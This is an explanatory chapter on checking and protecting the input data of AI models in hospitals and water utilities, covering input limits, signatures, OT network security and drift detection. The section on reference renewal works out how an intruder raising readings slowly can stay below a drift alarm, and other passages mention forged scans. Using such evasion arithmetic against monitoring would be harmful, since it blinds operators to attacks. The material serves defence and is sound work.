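Developers have evidence of a system's accuracy on their own data, but those data may not resemble the operator's. *Segmentation of Leukoaraiosis on Noncontrast Head CT Using CT‐MRI Paired Data* describes a model that measures damage to the brain's white matter. Nearly 98% of the scans used to develop it came from Siemens or Philips equipment, and about 90% had slices 5 mm thick. Of the outside scans used to test it, 23% came from GE scanners and 61% had thinner slices. A hospital with scans like these would get constant alarms if it compared them with the development set. Public datasets may not help either. The abdominal and chest scans from the Valencia region used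 in *Diagnostic Accuracy of a Multi-Target Artificial Intelligence Service* came without scanner models or exposure settings.

Local data are the better basis for detecting change if the hospital has checked the model's outputs on those data against confirmed diagnoses. Otherwise, the data only show what is usual at that hospital, which may include scans the model handles badly.

The sample size depends on the rarest valid input the sample should contain. Suppose one head scan in 200 shows a metal implant. A random sample of 200 scans has a 37% chance of containing none, and a sample of 600 still has a 5% chance. The example hospital produces 600 scans in three days, but that period will miss scans taken by weekend staff or scans of people who fell on ice in winter. The water company needs at least a full year of data because demand changes with the seasons, and even a year may not include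 a drought.

Someone also has to certify that the sample is clean, because software that learns its limits from a sample also learns the sample's defects. For the tank, an instrument technician could measure the depth by hand at the start and end of the period and at intervals in between. For the scans, a radiographer and a radiologist could review a random selection, then sign and date the result. Jung and colleagues point out that their check of known values accepts any wrong value that occurs in the reference data and rejects any valid value missing from it. If the sample looks doubtful, they advise operators to fall back on limits set by experts.

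### When renewal hides a slow change

Reference data go out of date when a hospital buys a new scanner or a town grows. Updating them automatically can fix this, but it can also make a slow attack or a slow decline part of what counts as normal.

Suppose customers draw an average of 100 cubic metres of water an hour, and an alarm sounds when the day's average differs from the reference average by more than 20. An intruder raises the flow reading by one more cubic metre an hour each day. Leaving aside ordinary variation, the alarm would sound on day 21 if the reference were fixed. If the software instead resets the reference every night to the average of the previous 30 days, the reference rises with the false readings, and the gap never exceeds 15.5. By day 100 the reading has reached twice the true demand without setting off the alarm.

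In general, if the error grows by d a day and the reference covers the previous n days, the gap settles at d(n + 1)/2. With a 60-day reference, the gap would have grown to 30.5 and raised the alarm, but an intruder could avoid this by increasing the error half as fast. A fault can escape detection in the same way, such as when a meter gradually clogs and reads a little lower each day.

An operator can protect itself by keeping the original certified sample and comparing every proposed replacement with both that sample and the most recent one. It can also renew the data after known events, such as the installation of a new scanner, rather than on a fixed schedule, and require a new manual measurement or set of confirmed diagnoses each time. This takes staff time, and a reference that stays fixed for long will raise more false alarms as the town grows. For readings that control equipment, those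 extra alarms are a smaller problem than a reference that drifts unnoticed.

### Valid inputs outside the limits

The main objection to strict limits is that they reject rare but valid cases, often when help is most needed. The FDA (2026) file for Annalise Enterprise lists the exclusions for an earlier product, Rapid NCCT Stroke. They cover scans with excessive patient motion, a haematoma (a collection of blood), or very thin or absent ventricles (the fluid-filled spaces inside the brain). A confused patient may be unable to lie still, and severe swelling can squeeze the ventricles almost shut, so these limits would exclude some of the sickest patients.

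In a plant, an emergency can look like a sensor fault. A burst main that drains 800 cubic metres an hour would lower the example tank by two metres an hour, more than twice the permitted 0.75 metres. If the software discards those readings and keeps the last one it accepted, the pump model will keep working as if the tank were nearly full.

Instead of rejecting an input outside the tested range, a system can process it and warn staff. If 2% of a hospital's 200 daily scans break a limit, staff will see four warnings a day, and they may stop reading them if many are harmless. The output is also less trustworthy because nobody has tested the model on such inputs.

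The harm from rejecting an input depends on what happens next. If the bleeding detector rejects a head scan, the scan waits its usual turn, as it would if the detector had missed a bleed. Rejecting a tank reading may leave the pumps running on old information, so the water company has more reason to issue a warning and keep showing the rejected reading in the control room.

Another option is to set separate limits for each kind of input. Innolitics reports that Annalise Enterprise, at its strictest setting, found 78.1% of strokes on slices thicker than 1.5 mm and 84.5% on thinner ones. A hospital that uses both thicknesses can accept both and expect more missed strokes on the thick slices. For another bleeding detector, Innolitics reports no statistically significant differences by slice thickness or scanner manufacturer, so there is less reason to set separate limits for it.

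Normal operation and emergencies need separate reference data. A water company that has had only two burst mains in ten years cannot learn much from them, so it would have to calculate its emergency limits from the size of its pipes. If the software switches to these wider limits whenever the water level falls quickly, a failing sensor or an intruder can also trigger the switch, so a separate pressure sensor or a member of staff should confirm the emergency.

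Impossible values are easier to handle. A reading of seven metres in a five-metre tank cannot be true, even in an emergency, so the software can reject it without losing a valid case. Some limits also require the software to reject valid inputs rather than accept them with a warning. The Scaida BrainCT-ICH file states that the product is not for patients under 22, so a 21-year-old with a suspected bleed has to wait for a radiologist without the model's help, even though the scan may look no different from a 22-year-old's.

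## Protecting data on the way to the model

A head scan can meet every limit in an input specification and still lead to a wrong result. It may come from a listed scanner and have the right slice thickness, yet belong to another patient or contain a tumour that somebody added. The operator therefore also needs evidence of where the data came from and what happened to them on the way to the model.

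Integrity means the data have not changed since a certain point, and provenance means they came from their stated source. A test scan that reaches the model intact from the wrong machine has integrity but a false provenance. If a network fault drops some slices from a scan on its way to the model, the scan loses its integrity even though it came from the right machine.

### Checksums, signatures and logs

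A checksum is a short code that a program calculates from a file before sending it and again on arrival. If the two codes differ, something has changed. A cryptographic hash is a checksum for which nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same code. Even a hash is little use if sent with the file, because an intruder who alters the file can calculate a new hash and replace the old one.

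The recipient needs a code that an intruder can't calculate. A message authentication code uses a secret key shared by the sender and recipient. Many small controllers can calculate it quickly enough, but it can't show which of them produced the message. The sender creates a digital signature with a private key that nobody else has, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. E-mail and online banking also rely on signatures and encryption (CISA, *Post-Quantum Considerations for Operational Technology*, 2024).

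An authenticated connection protects all data passing between two machines, usually with Transport Layer Security (TLS), which also secures web pages. TLS encrypts the traffic and uses certificates to confirm the identity of one or both machines. The protection ends when the data arrive, so an intruder on an image archive could alter a scan that was received over TLS. Access rights therefore have to limit who can change stored files.

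An append-only log makes later changes visible. If a technician corrects a tank reading, the original stays in the log and the correction becomes a new entry. Each entry contains a hash of the one before, so altering or deleting an old entry breaks the chain of hashes. An intruder with full control of the log could recalculate the whole chain, so the water company should keep a copy of the latest hash on a separate system.

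### What a signature on a CT scan shows

DICOM has supported digital signatures for many years. Suppose the hospital's CT scanner has its own private key. The signature then works as follows:

1. The scanner calculates a hash of the image and a selected set of header fields.
2. It signs the hash with its private key and stores the signature in the file, together with a certificate in which a trusted authority links the public key to that scanner.
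3. Before the model analyses the scan, a program checks that the hospital trusts the authority and that nobody has revoked the certificate.
4. The program recalculates the hash and uses the public key to compare it with the signed one.

If the hashes match, someone with the scanner's private key signed those pixels and fields, which have not changed since. This check would detect the forged tumours described earlier if the forger altered the scans after signing, but not if the forger had taken over the scanner, because the scanner would then sign the altered scans.

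A valid signature does not show that the scan belongs to the patient named in the header. If a technician selects the wrong name, the scanner signs the wrong name. If the signature doesn't cover the name field, someone can change the name later without invalidating the signature. The signature also stays valid indefinitely, so a program has to check the scan's date and unique number against the doctor's order to detect an old scan substituted for a new one.

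Harmless changes can also invalidate a signature. If the archive compresses an image or corrects a misspelt name, the check will fail. The hospital can avoid this by having the archive keep the original and sign each revision. It also needs a rule for unsigned scans, such as those from an older scanner. If the model accepts unsigned scans from every scanner, an intruder can hide a change by removing the signature.

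### Weak links in the hospital

The doctor's order is the first weak point. Older HL7 messages usually travel over a simple transport protocol that neither encrypts them nor checks the sender, so anyone with access to that part of the network could read or change an order. Comparing a scan's body part and contrast with the order is therefore only as reliable as the order's protection. FHIR messages can use TLS, the same encryption web pages use.

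Image transfers have a similar weakness. In a basic DICOM connection, a program identifies itself by a name it supplies, and the recipient may accept that name without proof. The standard's security profiles add TLS for connections and signatures for files. TLS alone would protect a scan on its way from the scanner to the archive and from there to the model, but only a signature would also cover it inside the archive.

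An archive reachable from the internet gives outsiders a chance to access its files directly. Mirsky and colleagues found 842 such archives in 2019, but many may have moved or closed since, and the researchers could not establish how many would let a stranger change a scan. A hospital can learn more by searching its own internet addresses for image servers and testing whether each one requires credentials.

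### Weak links in the plant

The electrical signal from the tank's level sensor can't carry a digital signature. The water company can first sign the reading at the controller, unless it buys a sensor that signs readings itself. Between the sensor and the controller, the company depends on locked cabinets and inspections.

The reading travels from the controller over an industrial protocol, a set of rules for messages between devices. Common protocols such as Modbus and DNP3 date from a time when engineers assumed every device on the network was trustworthy. According to CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), most OT networks still operate without authentication or encryption. Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on*, which covers a February 2026 CISA study, explains that an intruder who reaches such a network can impersonate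 a controller or change its messages without detection.

Attackers often get in through vendors' remote access. A pump manufacturer may need to diagnose a fault from another city, and anyone who steals the password can use the same connection. CISA recommends a jump host, a closely guarded computer that is the only entry point for remote sessions and requires a second proof of identity besides the password. The water company can open it for an agreed maintenance window and record the session. MeriTalk's *Experts Urge Feds to Adapt Zero Trust to Protect Critical Infrastructure* reports that Walid Dimachkie of the security company Appgate said at a conference that operators should assume contractors' devices may already be compromised. He also suggested that the intermediary system enter passwords automatically so that contractors never see them.

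Devices at the edge of the network are another entry point. After an attack on Poland's power grid, ITPro's *CISA shares lessons learned from Polish power grid hack* described how attackers can move from poorly secured edge devices deep into a control network. Mischa Beckett of the contractor GDIT told the conference about cyberattacks on water systems across the US Midwest in summer 2026 and cited an attribution to Iran. Such cases are good evidence that intruders reach plants but weaker evidence that they falsify data, since an intruder can disrupt a plant without altering any readings.

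### Why secure protocols spread slowly

MeriTalk reports that secure versions of the industrial protocols have existed for more than two decades. DNP3 and Modbus have secure extensions. OPC Unified Architecture (OPC UA), a newer protocol that connects equipment from different vendors, can sign messages with or without encrypting them. For power grids, the IEC 62351 standards add security to existing protocols. Nokia, which sells network equipment to utilities, lists TLS and message authentication codes for remote control systems, and encryption for IEC 61850, a family of protocols for substations.

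CISA interviewed companies in five sectors, including water and energy, to find out why operators rarely use these versions. According to WaterISAC's *CISA Releases “Barriers to Secure OT Communication” Guidance for Owners and Operators* (2026), CISA concluded that the obstacles are cost, complexity and operational risk, and that technical solutions are available. Interviews are good for identifying reasons, but they can't establish what share of plants each reason affects.

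Help Net Security reports that upgrading a component for secure communication can cost as much as the component did originally, sometimes with licence fees on top. Certificates also expire, and the people interviewed feared that an expired certificate could make a device drop a safety message. Engineers usually look after the devices while the security team manages the certificates, so it may be nobody's job to renew them.

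Response time is a sound reason not to sign every message in a substation. IEC 61850 allows no more than 3 milliseconds from end to end for certain protection messages, such as one that tells a circuit breaker to open, and an old device may not have the computing power to sign and check a message in that time. The limit is a weak objection to signing the data that go to a model, because most AI inputs are far less urgent. If the pump model takes a reading every minute, even half a second for the signature would make no practical difference.

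Certification can slow changes that are technically easy. A hospital can't install new security software on a CT scanner without the manufacturer, which has to establish that the altered device is still safe. The same is true of a certified safety controller in a plant. Richard Groome of the security company e2e-assure argues in Industrial News' *CISA flags OT comms barriers for operators* (2026) that many sites cannot safely add cryptography to existing equipment and will have to rely on monitoring and layered controls. His company has a commercial interest in this advice, but CISA gives similar advice for equipment that can't support secure protocols.

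Companies can avoid some of the cost by signing without encrypting. Signing protects integrity and provenance, while encryption keeps the content secret. Many interviewees assumed that secure communication meant encrypting everything and worried that they could no longer inspect the traffic. In its zero-trust guide, CISA treats signing as more important than encryption within a plant. If a certificate expires, the recipient can still read a message that was signed but not encrypted, and continue with a warning. CISA calls for encrypting data that enter or leave the control network. Under that advice, the water company would sign the level reading it sends to the historian, and both sign and encrypt the reading it sends to a cloud service.

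Another way to keep old equipment is to "wrap" its messages. The company installs one gateway near the controller and another near the historian, and the two gateways pass the equipment's messages through a protected connection. The short stretch between the controller and its gateway remains open to anyone who can plug in a device there.

A recorded message still has a valid signature, so neither signing nor wrapping stops replay unless each message also contains the time or a sequence number. Even then, an intruder who has taken over the controller, as Stuxnet did at Natanz, can put a new time on old readings and sign them.

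### Zones and one-way transfer

Network separation divides a plant into zones and limits the traffic between them to what the plant needs. A firewall between zones may block everything except readings sent to the historian. If an intruder gets into the billing system, the firewall should keep them from the pumps. CISA warns that separation can fail when staff carry files between zones on a memory stick or write firewall rules that are too permissive.

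AI systems that use plant data rarely need access to the plant itself, so CISA and its partner agencies encourage designs in which the plant pushes data out to the AI system, which has no standing connection into the OT network. At the water company, the historian could send new readings every minute to a copy in a buffer zone between the plant and the office, and the pump model would read from that copy. An intruder who took over the model could see the readings in the copy but would have no direct route to the controllers.

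A data diode enforces one-way data flow in hardware. One common type has a light source on the plant's side of an optical cable and only a light detector on the other, so no data can travel back. Because the receiving side can't request lost readings, the sender should number the readings to make gaps visible. The pump model's recommendations need a separate route back to the plant. Control-room staff might read them on a separate screen and enter the settings by hand, which is practical for a few changes a day but not for one every minute.

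One-way transfer protects the plant from the AI system better than it protects the AI system from bad data, because a diode passes false level readings along with true ones. It protects input data indirectly, by leaving outsiders fewer routes to the sensors, controllers and historian where the readings originate.

A hospital can limit each machine on its imaging network to the connections it needs, so that the scanner sends only to the archive and the AI program returns results only to the worklist. It can't make the network entirely one-way, because findings have to return to the worklist. Hospitals also have OT, including energy controls, ventilation, door locks and alarms, according to AHA's *Agencies release joint guide on zero trust adoption in operational technology*. A ventilation contractor doesn't need access to the CT scanner's network.

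Each new link also creates a dependency. In guidance on OT connectivity led by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, ASD's ACSC (2026) asks companies to consider whether a connection would make a plant reliant on outside services and so harder to isolate during an incident. The water company should be sure it can cut the link to the pump model and still supply water.

### Zero trust

In many older networks, a device that gets past the outer firewall can communicate with almost anything inside. Under zero trust, being on the network is not enough to give a user or device access. Each request must come from a known user or device with permission for that action, and the designers assume an intruder is already inside. At the water company, the pump model's account could read levels and flows but not change them, and the historian would accept a tank reading only from the tank's own controller.

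CISA published the main US guide for plants in April 2026 with the FBI and the Departments of War, Energy and State. The guide rejects the blanket use of office security methods in plants, where locking out the wrong person can be dangerous. For example, an operator who has to stop an overflowing tank can't wait for a password reset. The guide therefore calls for short-lived, strictly audited emergency accounts that bypass the usual checks. It also advises companies to keep office and plant login systems separate, so that a stolen office password doesn't work in the control room.

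For equipment that can't authenticate messages, the guide suggests monitoring message timing. If the controller normally sends one level reading every ten seconds and the historian begins to receive two in that interval, a second device may be impersonating the controller. An intruder who replaces messages one for one would not trigger this check.

On 8 October 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) published its own zero-trust guidance for OT. It is primarily for defence networks, but the NSA says it also applies to those who protect critical infrastructure, MeriTalk reports. The announcement sets no deadline. As an indication of the work involved, the Pentagon's list from November 2025 contains 105 activities and outcomes for OT, 84 of them at the minimum level, according to MeriTalk. A small water company could not do all of this soon, so Dimachkie's advice to start by identifying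 every remote access route is more realistic.

### The ten practices for AI data

The May 2025 guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommends ten practices for securing AI data. The agencies do not sort them by whether they apply to live inputs or training data, so the right-hand column does this based on their explanation of each practice.

| Practice | Main measures | Where it applies |
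|---|---|---|
| 1. Use reliable sources and track provenance | Record each item's origin and path in a signed, append-only log | Both |
| 2. Verify integrity in storage and transit | Checksums and cryptographic hashes | Both |
| 3. Sign trusted revisions | Sign the original and every later change | Training data |
| 4. Use trusted infrastructure | Zero trust; protected areas for processing | Both |
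| 5. Classify data and control access | Match protection to sensitivity; treat outputs like inputs | Both |
| 6. Encrypt data | In storage, in transit and during processing | Both |
| 7. Store data securely | Certified storage devices | Training data and saved inputs |
| 8. Preserve privacy | Mask personal details; train without pooling records | Mostly training data |
| 9. Delete data securely | Erase drives before reuse or disposal | Training data and saved inputs |
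| 10. Keep assessing risks | Review threats and incidents regularly | Both |

The practice on signatures covers only data used to train a model or adjust it later, so an operator could follow it fully and still feed its model unsigned tank readings. When the water company retrains its demand model on readings from the historian, those readings become training data and the practice applies to them. The agencies advise checking the database's certificate before each training run. If the check fails, they advise stopping the run and auditing the database for changes.

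The practice on encryption goes further than CISA's zero-trust guide, which says many routine process values are not worth encrypting on equipment with limited computing power. A company can follow both by encrypting readings once they leave the control network. The readings are then part of larger collections, which CISA and its partners warn could help an attacker plan a more targeted attack on the plant.

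### When the sensor itself is wrong

None of these controls can correct a reading that is false from the start. If the level sensor jams, the controller signs the wrong level, the gateway protects it and the log preserves it. Someone who holds an object under an ultrasonic level sensor, which measures the distance to the nearest surface, can produce the same result without touching the network. In their advice on labelling the origin of media files, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners likewise accept that provenance information alone can't establish whether content is true.

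The remedy is to measure the same thing with several independent sensors. With two level sensors, the water company can see that they disagree but not which one is wrong. With three, it can use the middle value, which stays close to the truth if any one sensor fails. Suppose each sensor gives a false reading on 1% of days, independently of the others. The chance that at least two are wrong on the same day is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%. This would reduce the number of bad days from nearly four a year to about one every nine years.

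That figure depends heavily on the sensors failing independently. Three identical sensors in the same tank may all collect limescale, and one software fault may affect all of them. If a tenth of each sensor's bad days come from a cause that affects all three, the chance of a false middle value rises to about 0.12%, which makes three sensors about eight times better than one instead of more than thirty times. Using different types of sensor helps, such as a pressure sensor at the bottom of the tank and an ultrasonic sensor above the water. An intruder who controls a shared controller can falsify all three readings at once, so at least one sensor also needs its own controller and route to the control room. Comparing the tank level with inflow and outflow remains a useful further check.

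The company has to buy, install and calibrate the extra sensors, and deal with more faults. If faults are again assumed to be independent, at least one of three sensors would be wrong on about 3% of days, or 11 days a year, and a technician would have to look into each disagreement. A weekly manual measurement is much cheaper, but a fault could go unnoticed for days. CISA and its partners also suggest training staff to check AI outputs against other instruments and their own senses.

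Hospitals are less able to repeat measurements. A second CT scan would expose the patient to more radiation, so the hospital has to rely on other evidence, such as an identity check at the scanner and the patient's earlier images. A laboratory can repeat a blood test more easily, though taking a new sample requires time and causes discomfort.

Few operators can afford to triplicate every sensor. Beckett's advice to start with the systems where an unauthorised change could cause immediate physical harm is also sensible for allocating sensors. The water company might install three level sensors in a tank that could flood a street and keep one in a tank that overflows harmlessly into a reservoir.

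## Detecting change across many inputs

Tests of individual scans can't reveal a change in the overall mix of scans. A head scan with 4 mm slices is within the example hospital's limits, and a valid signature can show that it came from the right scanner. But if the share of thick-slice scans doubles within a month, the bleeding detector is working on a different mix from the one the hospital checked it on.

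To detect data drift of this kind, an operator compares recent inputs, such as those from the past day or month, with its reference data. Two groups of patients are never identical, so the operator also has to work out how large a difference chance alone would produce.

### The population stability index

Banks use the population stability index (PSI) to check whether new loan applicants still resemble the people whose records they used to build a credit score. A hospital can use it in the same way for scans. It sorts the values into bins and calculates each bin's share of the inputs, rᵢ in the reference data and aᵢ in the recent window:

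PSI = Σ (aᵢ − rᵢ) × ln(aᵢ / rᵢ)

A bin adds to the total whether its share rises or falls, because the difference and the logarithm always have the same sign. The table shows the calculation for a hospital that has started taking more thick-slice scans.

| Slice thickness | Reference share (rᵢ) | Recent share (aᵢ) | aᵢ − rᵢ | ln(aᵢ / rᵢ) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1.5 mm | 70% | 50% | −0.20 | −0.336 | 0.067 |
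| 1.5 to 3 mm | 20% | 30% | 0.10 | 0.405 | 0.041 |
| 3 to 5 mm | 10% | 20% | 0.10 | 0.693 | 0.069 |

The PSI is about 0.18. By convention, a value below 0.1 means no important change, 0.1 to 0.25 warrants investigation, and anything higher suggests the model needs rebuilding. These cut-offs are a rule of thumb and do not vary with the number of inputs.

Even if nothing has changed, chance alone produces an average PSI of about (B − 1)/n when the reference set is very large, where B is the number of bins and n is the number of recent inputs. With three bins, this is 2/n, or 0.01 for 200 scans and 0.1 for 20. A small clinic with 20 scans a day would therefore reach the first cut-off on an average day. On about one day in eight, it would have no scans in the thickest bin, and the PSI couldn't be calculated because the logarithm of zero is undefined. Software usually replaces the zero with a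 small share. A share of 0.01 adds 0.21 to the PSI, while 0.001 adds 0.46.

With many inputs, the cut-offs are too lax. The example hospital takes 2,000 head scans in ten days, and with that many scans, chance adds only about 0.001 to the PSI. If the shares moved to 62%, 25% and 13%, the PSI would be 0.03, far more than chance would produce but well below the 0.1 cut-off. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (2023) describes both errors in banking and proposes a measure whose cut-offs depend on the sample size and the number of categories.

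### The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test needs no bins, so it suits continuous values such as a patient's age. For every value x, the operator calculates the share of inputs at or below x in each group. The test statistic D is the largest gap between the two shares:

D = max |F(x) − G(x)|

Suppose 40% of patients in the reference data are under 65, compared with 55% of yesterday's patients, and the gap is smaller at every other age. D, the largest gap, is then 0.15. With a large reference set and a false alarm rate of 5%, the alarm threshold is about 1.36/√n, where n is the number of patients that day. The threshold is 0.10 for 200 patients and 0.19 for 50, so the same gap would raise an alarm with 200 patients but not with 50.

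The test is poor at detecting changes at the extremes. If very noisy scans rise from 1% to 6% of the total, the gap is only 0.05, which is too small to raise an alarm with 200 scans. Yet these may be the scans the model handles worst.

The test also assumes that the inputs are independent. This is roughly true of patients but not of a water tank, where each reading is almost the same as the one a minute earlier. A day's 1,440 readings contain far less information than 1,440 patients' ages, so the test would raise false alarms on most days. The water company could instead compare one value a day, such as the level at 6 a.m., but it would then need a month to collect 30 values.

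### Comparing whole images and records

PSI and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test check one variable at a time, so they can miss a change in how variables relate to each other. Images also have no obvious list of variables to test. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (Zamzmi, Nelson and colleagues, 2024) found that the average and spread of brightness, together with simple measures of texture, were not enough to tell chest X-rays from other medical images.

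The usual solution is to pass each image through a neural network and compare the features it calculates, typically a few hundred numbers that summarise the image. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how far two groups of features differ. It uses a similarity function k, which is 1 for identical inputs and close to 0 for very different ones:

MMD² = E[k(r, r′)] + E[k(a, a′)] − 2E[k(r, a)]

The first term is the average similarity between two reference inputs, the second between two recent inputs, and the third between one of each. If the groups have the same distribution, the terms cancel out. To test whether chance could explain a result, a program pools the inputs, divides them at random into two new groups and recalculates the MMD, perhaps 999 times. If 19 of the random divisions give a value at least as large as the real one, the p-value is (1 + 19)/(1 + 999), or 0.02. A small p-value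 means that chance would rarely produce a difference that large.

Another option is to train a classifier to tell recent inputs from reference inputs. If the two groups are alike, it should do no better than chance. Suppose it is tested on 100 inputs from each group, none of them used in training, and sorts 120 of the 200 correctly. Chance alone would produce at least that many correct answers only about three times in a thousand, so the inputs have probably changed. Staff can then look at the inputs that the classifier most confidently labels as recent, which may show what has changed.

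*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) was an early comparison of such methods, using several datasets altered by changes of different kinds and sizes. A two-sample test on features from an already trained classifier performed best overall. Classifiers trained to separate old inputs from new ones were more useful for describing a change and judging whether it was harmful. Much of the later hospital research uses the same approach.

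### Small changes that persist

A test on each day's inputs has no memory, so it can miss a small change that lasts for weeks. The cumulative sum (CUSUM) control chart, which came from factory quality control, adds up the daily deviations from the normal average μ:

Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ − μ − K)

Here xᵢ is the value for day i, and K is an allowance for ordinary variation. The chart raises an alarm when S passes a limit H, and a second sum detects falling values in the same way.

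Suppose the average noise in a day's scans is normally 10, with a standard deviation of 1, and rises to 11 after a scanner repair. With K at 0.5 and H at 5, the sum grows by about half a point a day and triggers an alarm after roughly ten days. An operator who waited for a single day above 13, three standard deviations from normal, would wait 44 days on average.

A lower limit gives faster detection but more false alarms. Prathapan, Samala and colleagues, in *Quantifying input data drift in medical machine learning models*, simulated a daily accuracy score that fell from 0.86 to 0.83 and had a standard deviation of 0.05. With the limit H at four standard deviations, the chart took an average of 26.5 days to detect the fall and raised a false alarm about every 404 days. With H at five, it took an average of 37.2 days but raised about a third as many false alarms, roughly one every 1,251 days.

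Despite the paper's title, the researchers, half of them from the FDA, charted accuracy rather than inputs. The same arithmetic applies to a daily average of either. Their detection delays are long partly because they set the allowance to 0.6 standard deviations, the same size as the fall in accuracy. After the fall, the deviation and the allowance cancel out on average, so the sum reaches the limit only through random variation. Setting the allowance to half the change of interest, a common choice, would detect the fall sooner but raise more false alarms if the limit stayed the same.

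Operators can use AIM-CU, a tool Prathapan has presented, to calculate these settings from an acceptable false alarm rate and estimate the resulting delay. The international standard described in iTeh Standards' *Control charts* also gives general decision rules.

### Hundreds of tests a day

Suppose a hospital has a model with 91 inputs that predicts which patients may die, and the hospital tests each input for change every day at a false alarm rate of 5%. Even if nothing had changed, it would get between four and five false alarms a day on average, and staff would soon learn to ignore the alarms. If the inputs were independent, there would be at least one false alarm on 99% of days.

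The simplest correction is to divide the false alarm rate by the number of tests. At 0.05/91 per test, the hospital would get false alarms on at most 5% of days, or about 18 days a year. To limit false alarms to about one a year, the hospital would have to divide the rate by a further 18. With 200 patients a day, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov threshold would then rise from 0.10 to 0.17, and the shift in patients' ages from the earlier example would no longer raise an alarm.

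Other remedies lose less. The hospital can run a single joint test on all 91 inputs and look at individual inputs only when that test raises an alarm. It can also test the few most important inputs every day and the rest once a month. Waiting for a second alarm before acting works well if the two alarms use data from different patients, but badly with a rolling 14-day window, because consecutive windows share 13 days of data and a chance alarm will often repeat the next day.

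### What hospital studies found

The COVID-19 pandemic was a natural test of drift detection. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) used 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a hospital group in Ontario, Canada. A neural network predicted 14 findings for each X-ray. The team repeatedly compared 500 X-rays from one 30-day period with 500 from an earlier one, using maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) on image features combined with the network's outputs.

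The test detected the arrival of COVID-19 after a delay, while the network's average area under the curve (AUC) hardly changed. Kore and colleagues conclude that accuracy is a poor indicator of drift. The stable AUC is weaker evidence that the network remained safe to use, because COVID-19 was not one of the 14 findings it covered. The network could have called an infected lung normal without affecting the AUC. The team also made no correction for repeated testing, so some of the alarms may be due to chance.

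Smaller changes required far more images. When the researchers artificially added male patients, the test never detected the change with 500 X-rays, and with 4,000 it did so only after they had replaced 40% of the sample with men. A hospital that takes 200 X-rays a day would need 20 days to collect that many, and a small one would need months. Sensitivity also varied by age, with the test detecting the change after 5% more patients aged 18 to 35 were added, compared with 30% for patients over 65. The researchers could not explain the difference, so a hospital can't assume its detector protects all patients equally.

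Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, studied the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. Their model used 91 inputs to predict whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks. They detected shifts by applying maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) to the model's predictions, which required no confirmed outcomes, and then checked whether the shifts had affected accuracy.

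The method detected changes in patients' ages and in whether patients came from nursing homes or other hospitals. It also detected changes in how often one hospital ordered two blood tests, BNP and D-dimer. With these changes, the AUC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12, a serious loss. A model from community hospitals lost accuracy for older patients at teaching hospitals, but the method found no shift from teaching hospitals to community hospitals.

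The method found no shift when two hospitals switched to a more sensitive troponin test, although such a switch can alter what a result means. It also missed COVID-19 when the researchers compared the whole pandemic period with earlier years, and detected it only with a rolling 14-day window, in April 2020. Whether a hospital detects a short-lived change can therefore depend on the length of the window.

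Subasri and colleagues also report that updating the model after each alarm raised its AUC by 0.44 during the pandemic, compared with leaving it unchanged. That figure is hard to believe because the AUC can't exceed 1, so the unchanged model would have scored at most 0.56, barely better than chance. It had scored between 0.75 and 0.87 across the main disease groups. The claimed benefit of updating needs confirmation, but the evidence that the team could detect shifts does not depend on this number.

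Zamzmi and colleagues at the FDA tested control charts on a simpler problem, the wrong kind of image reaching a model. They simulated a hospital with 100 images a day for 60 days. In the first month, up to 1% of the CT images showed the body from the wrong direction, and in the second month 3% to 5% did. A CUSUM chart detected the change within two to four days, depending on the allowance. A chart of daily averages with limits at three standard deviations raised its only alarm a week after the change and then returned to normal. Results for chest X-rays were similar, with a CUSUM delay of one or two days.

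These delays are probably too optimistic for a working hospital. For the CT experiment, the researchers trained the feature network on labelled examples of the error it had to detect. The CUSUM charts raised no false alarms in the first month, but even a chart that averaged one a month would often raise none in 30 days. When the researchers tried to detect children's X-rays among those of adults, the chart did raise several false alarms before the change.

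### Should operators monitor inputs or accuracy?

Kore and colleagues argue for monitoring inputs because correct answers often arrive late or cost too much to obtain. A hospital may not know for months whether a patient's cancer has returned, but it can compare today's scans with the reference data tonight. They add that drift can also distort measured accuracy. For example, a model might be right for 92% of men and 80% of women, and the hospital might check 90 men and 10 women each month because that was once its mix of patients. If the mix reverses but the hospital still checks 90 men and 10 women, measured accuracy stays at 90.8% while real accuracy falls to 81.2%.

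One reason to monitor accuracy is that an alarm about inputs does not establish harm. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, made 30 artificial changes to chest X-rays, such as blurring them or lowering the contrast, and ran the altered images through two public classifiers. With 200 images in each group, a test on the classifiers' internal features raised an alarm in 97% of cases, compared with 52% for a test on their outputs. Both tests had false alarm rates of 3% to 7% on unchanged images.

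The team then altered the internal features in a way that mathematically could not affect any output. Every prediction stayed the same, but the feature test raised an alarm all six times, while the output test raised none. This is strong evidence that a statistically correct alarm can be irrelevant to patients. It doesn't show how often that happens in practice, because the researchers made the changes themselves. Both classifiers were less accurate than the team had required in advance, although two better ones gave similar results.

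Harm can also occur without a visible change in the inputs. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* gives the example of a model trained before vaccination to predict COVID-19 deaths. It would overestimate the risk once most patients were vaccinated, but their data might look much the same as before unless the model received their vaccination status. The sepsis alerts at Michigan involved a similar change in what a fever indicated.

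The choice between monitoring a system's inputs and measuring its accuracy directly should depend largely on how quickly the correct answers arrive. A radiologist reads every head scan anyway, so the example hospital, with ten bleeds a day, has 100 confirmed bleeds after ten days. If the detector's success rate on those cases fell from 86% to 76%, the drop would be about three times the typical variation due to chance. For a disease that appears once a week, collecting 100 cases would take two years, so monitoring inputs is the only timely option.

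The water company can compare its demand forecast with measured demand within hours, once customers have used the water. But it measures demand with the same flow meters that supply the model's inputs. If a meter reads low, the forecast and the measured demand will both be low, and the forecast may still appear accurate. The company therefore still has to check its inputs.

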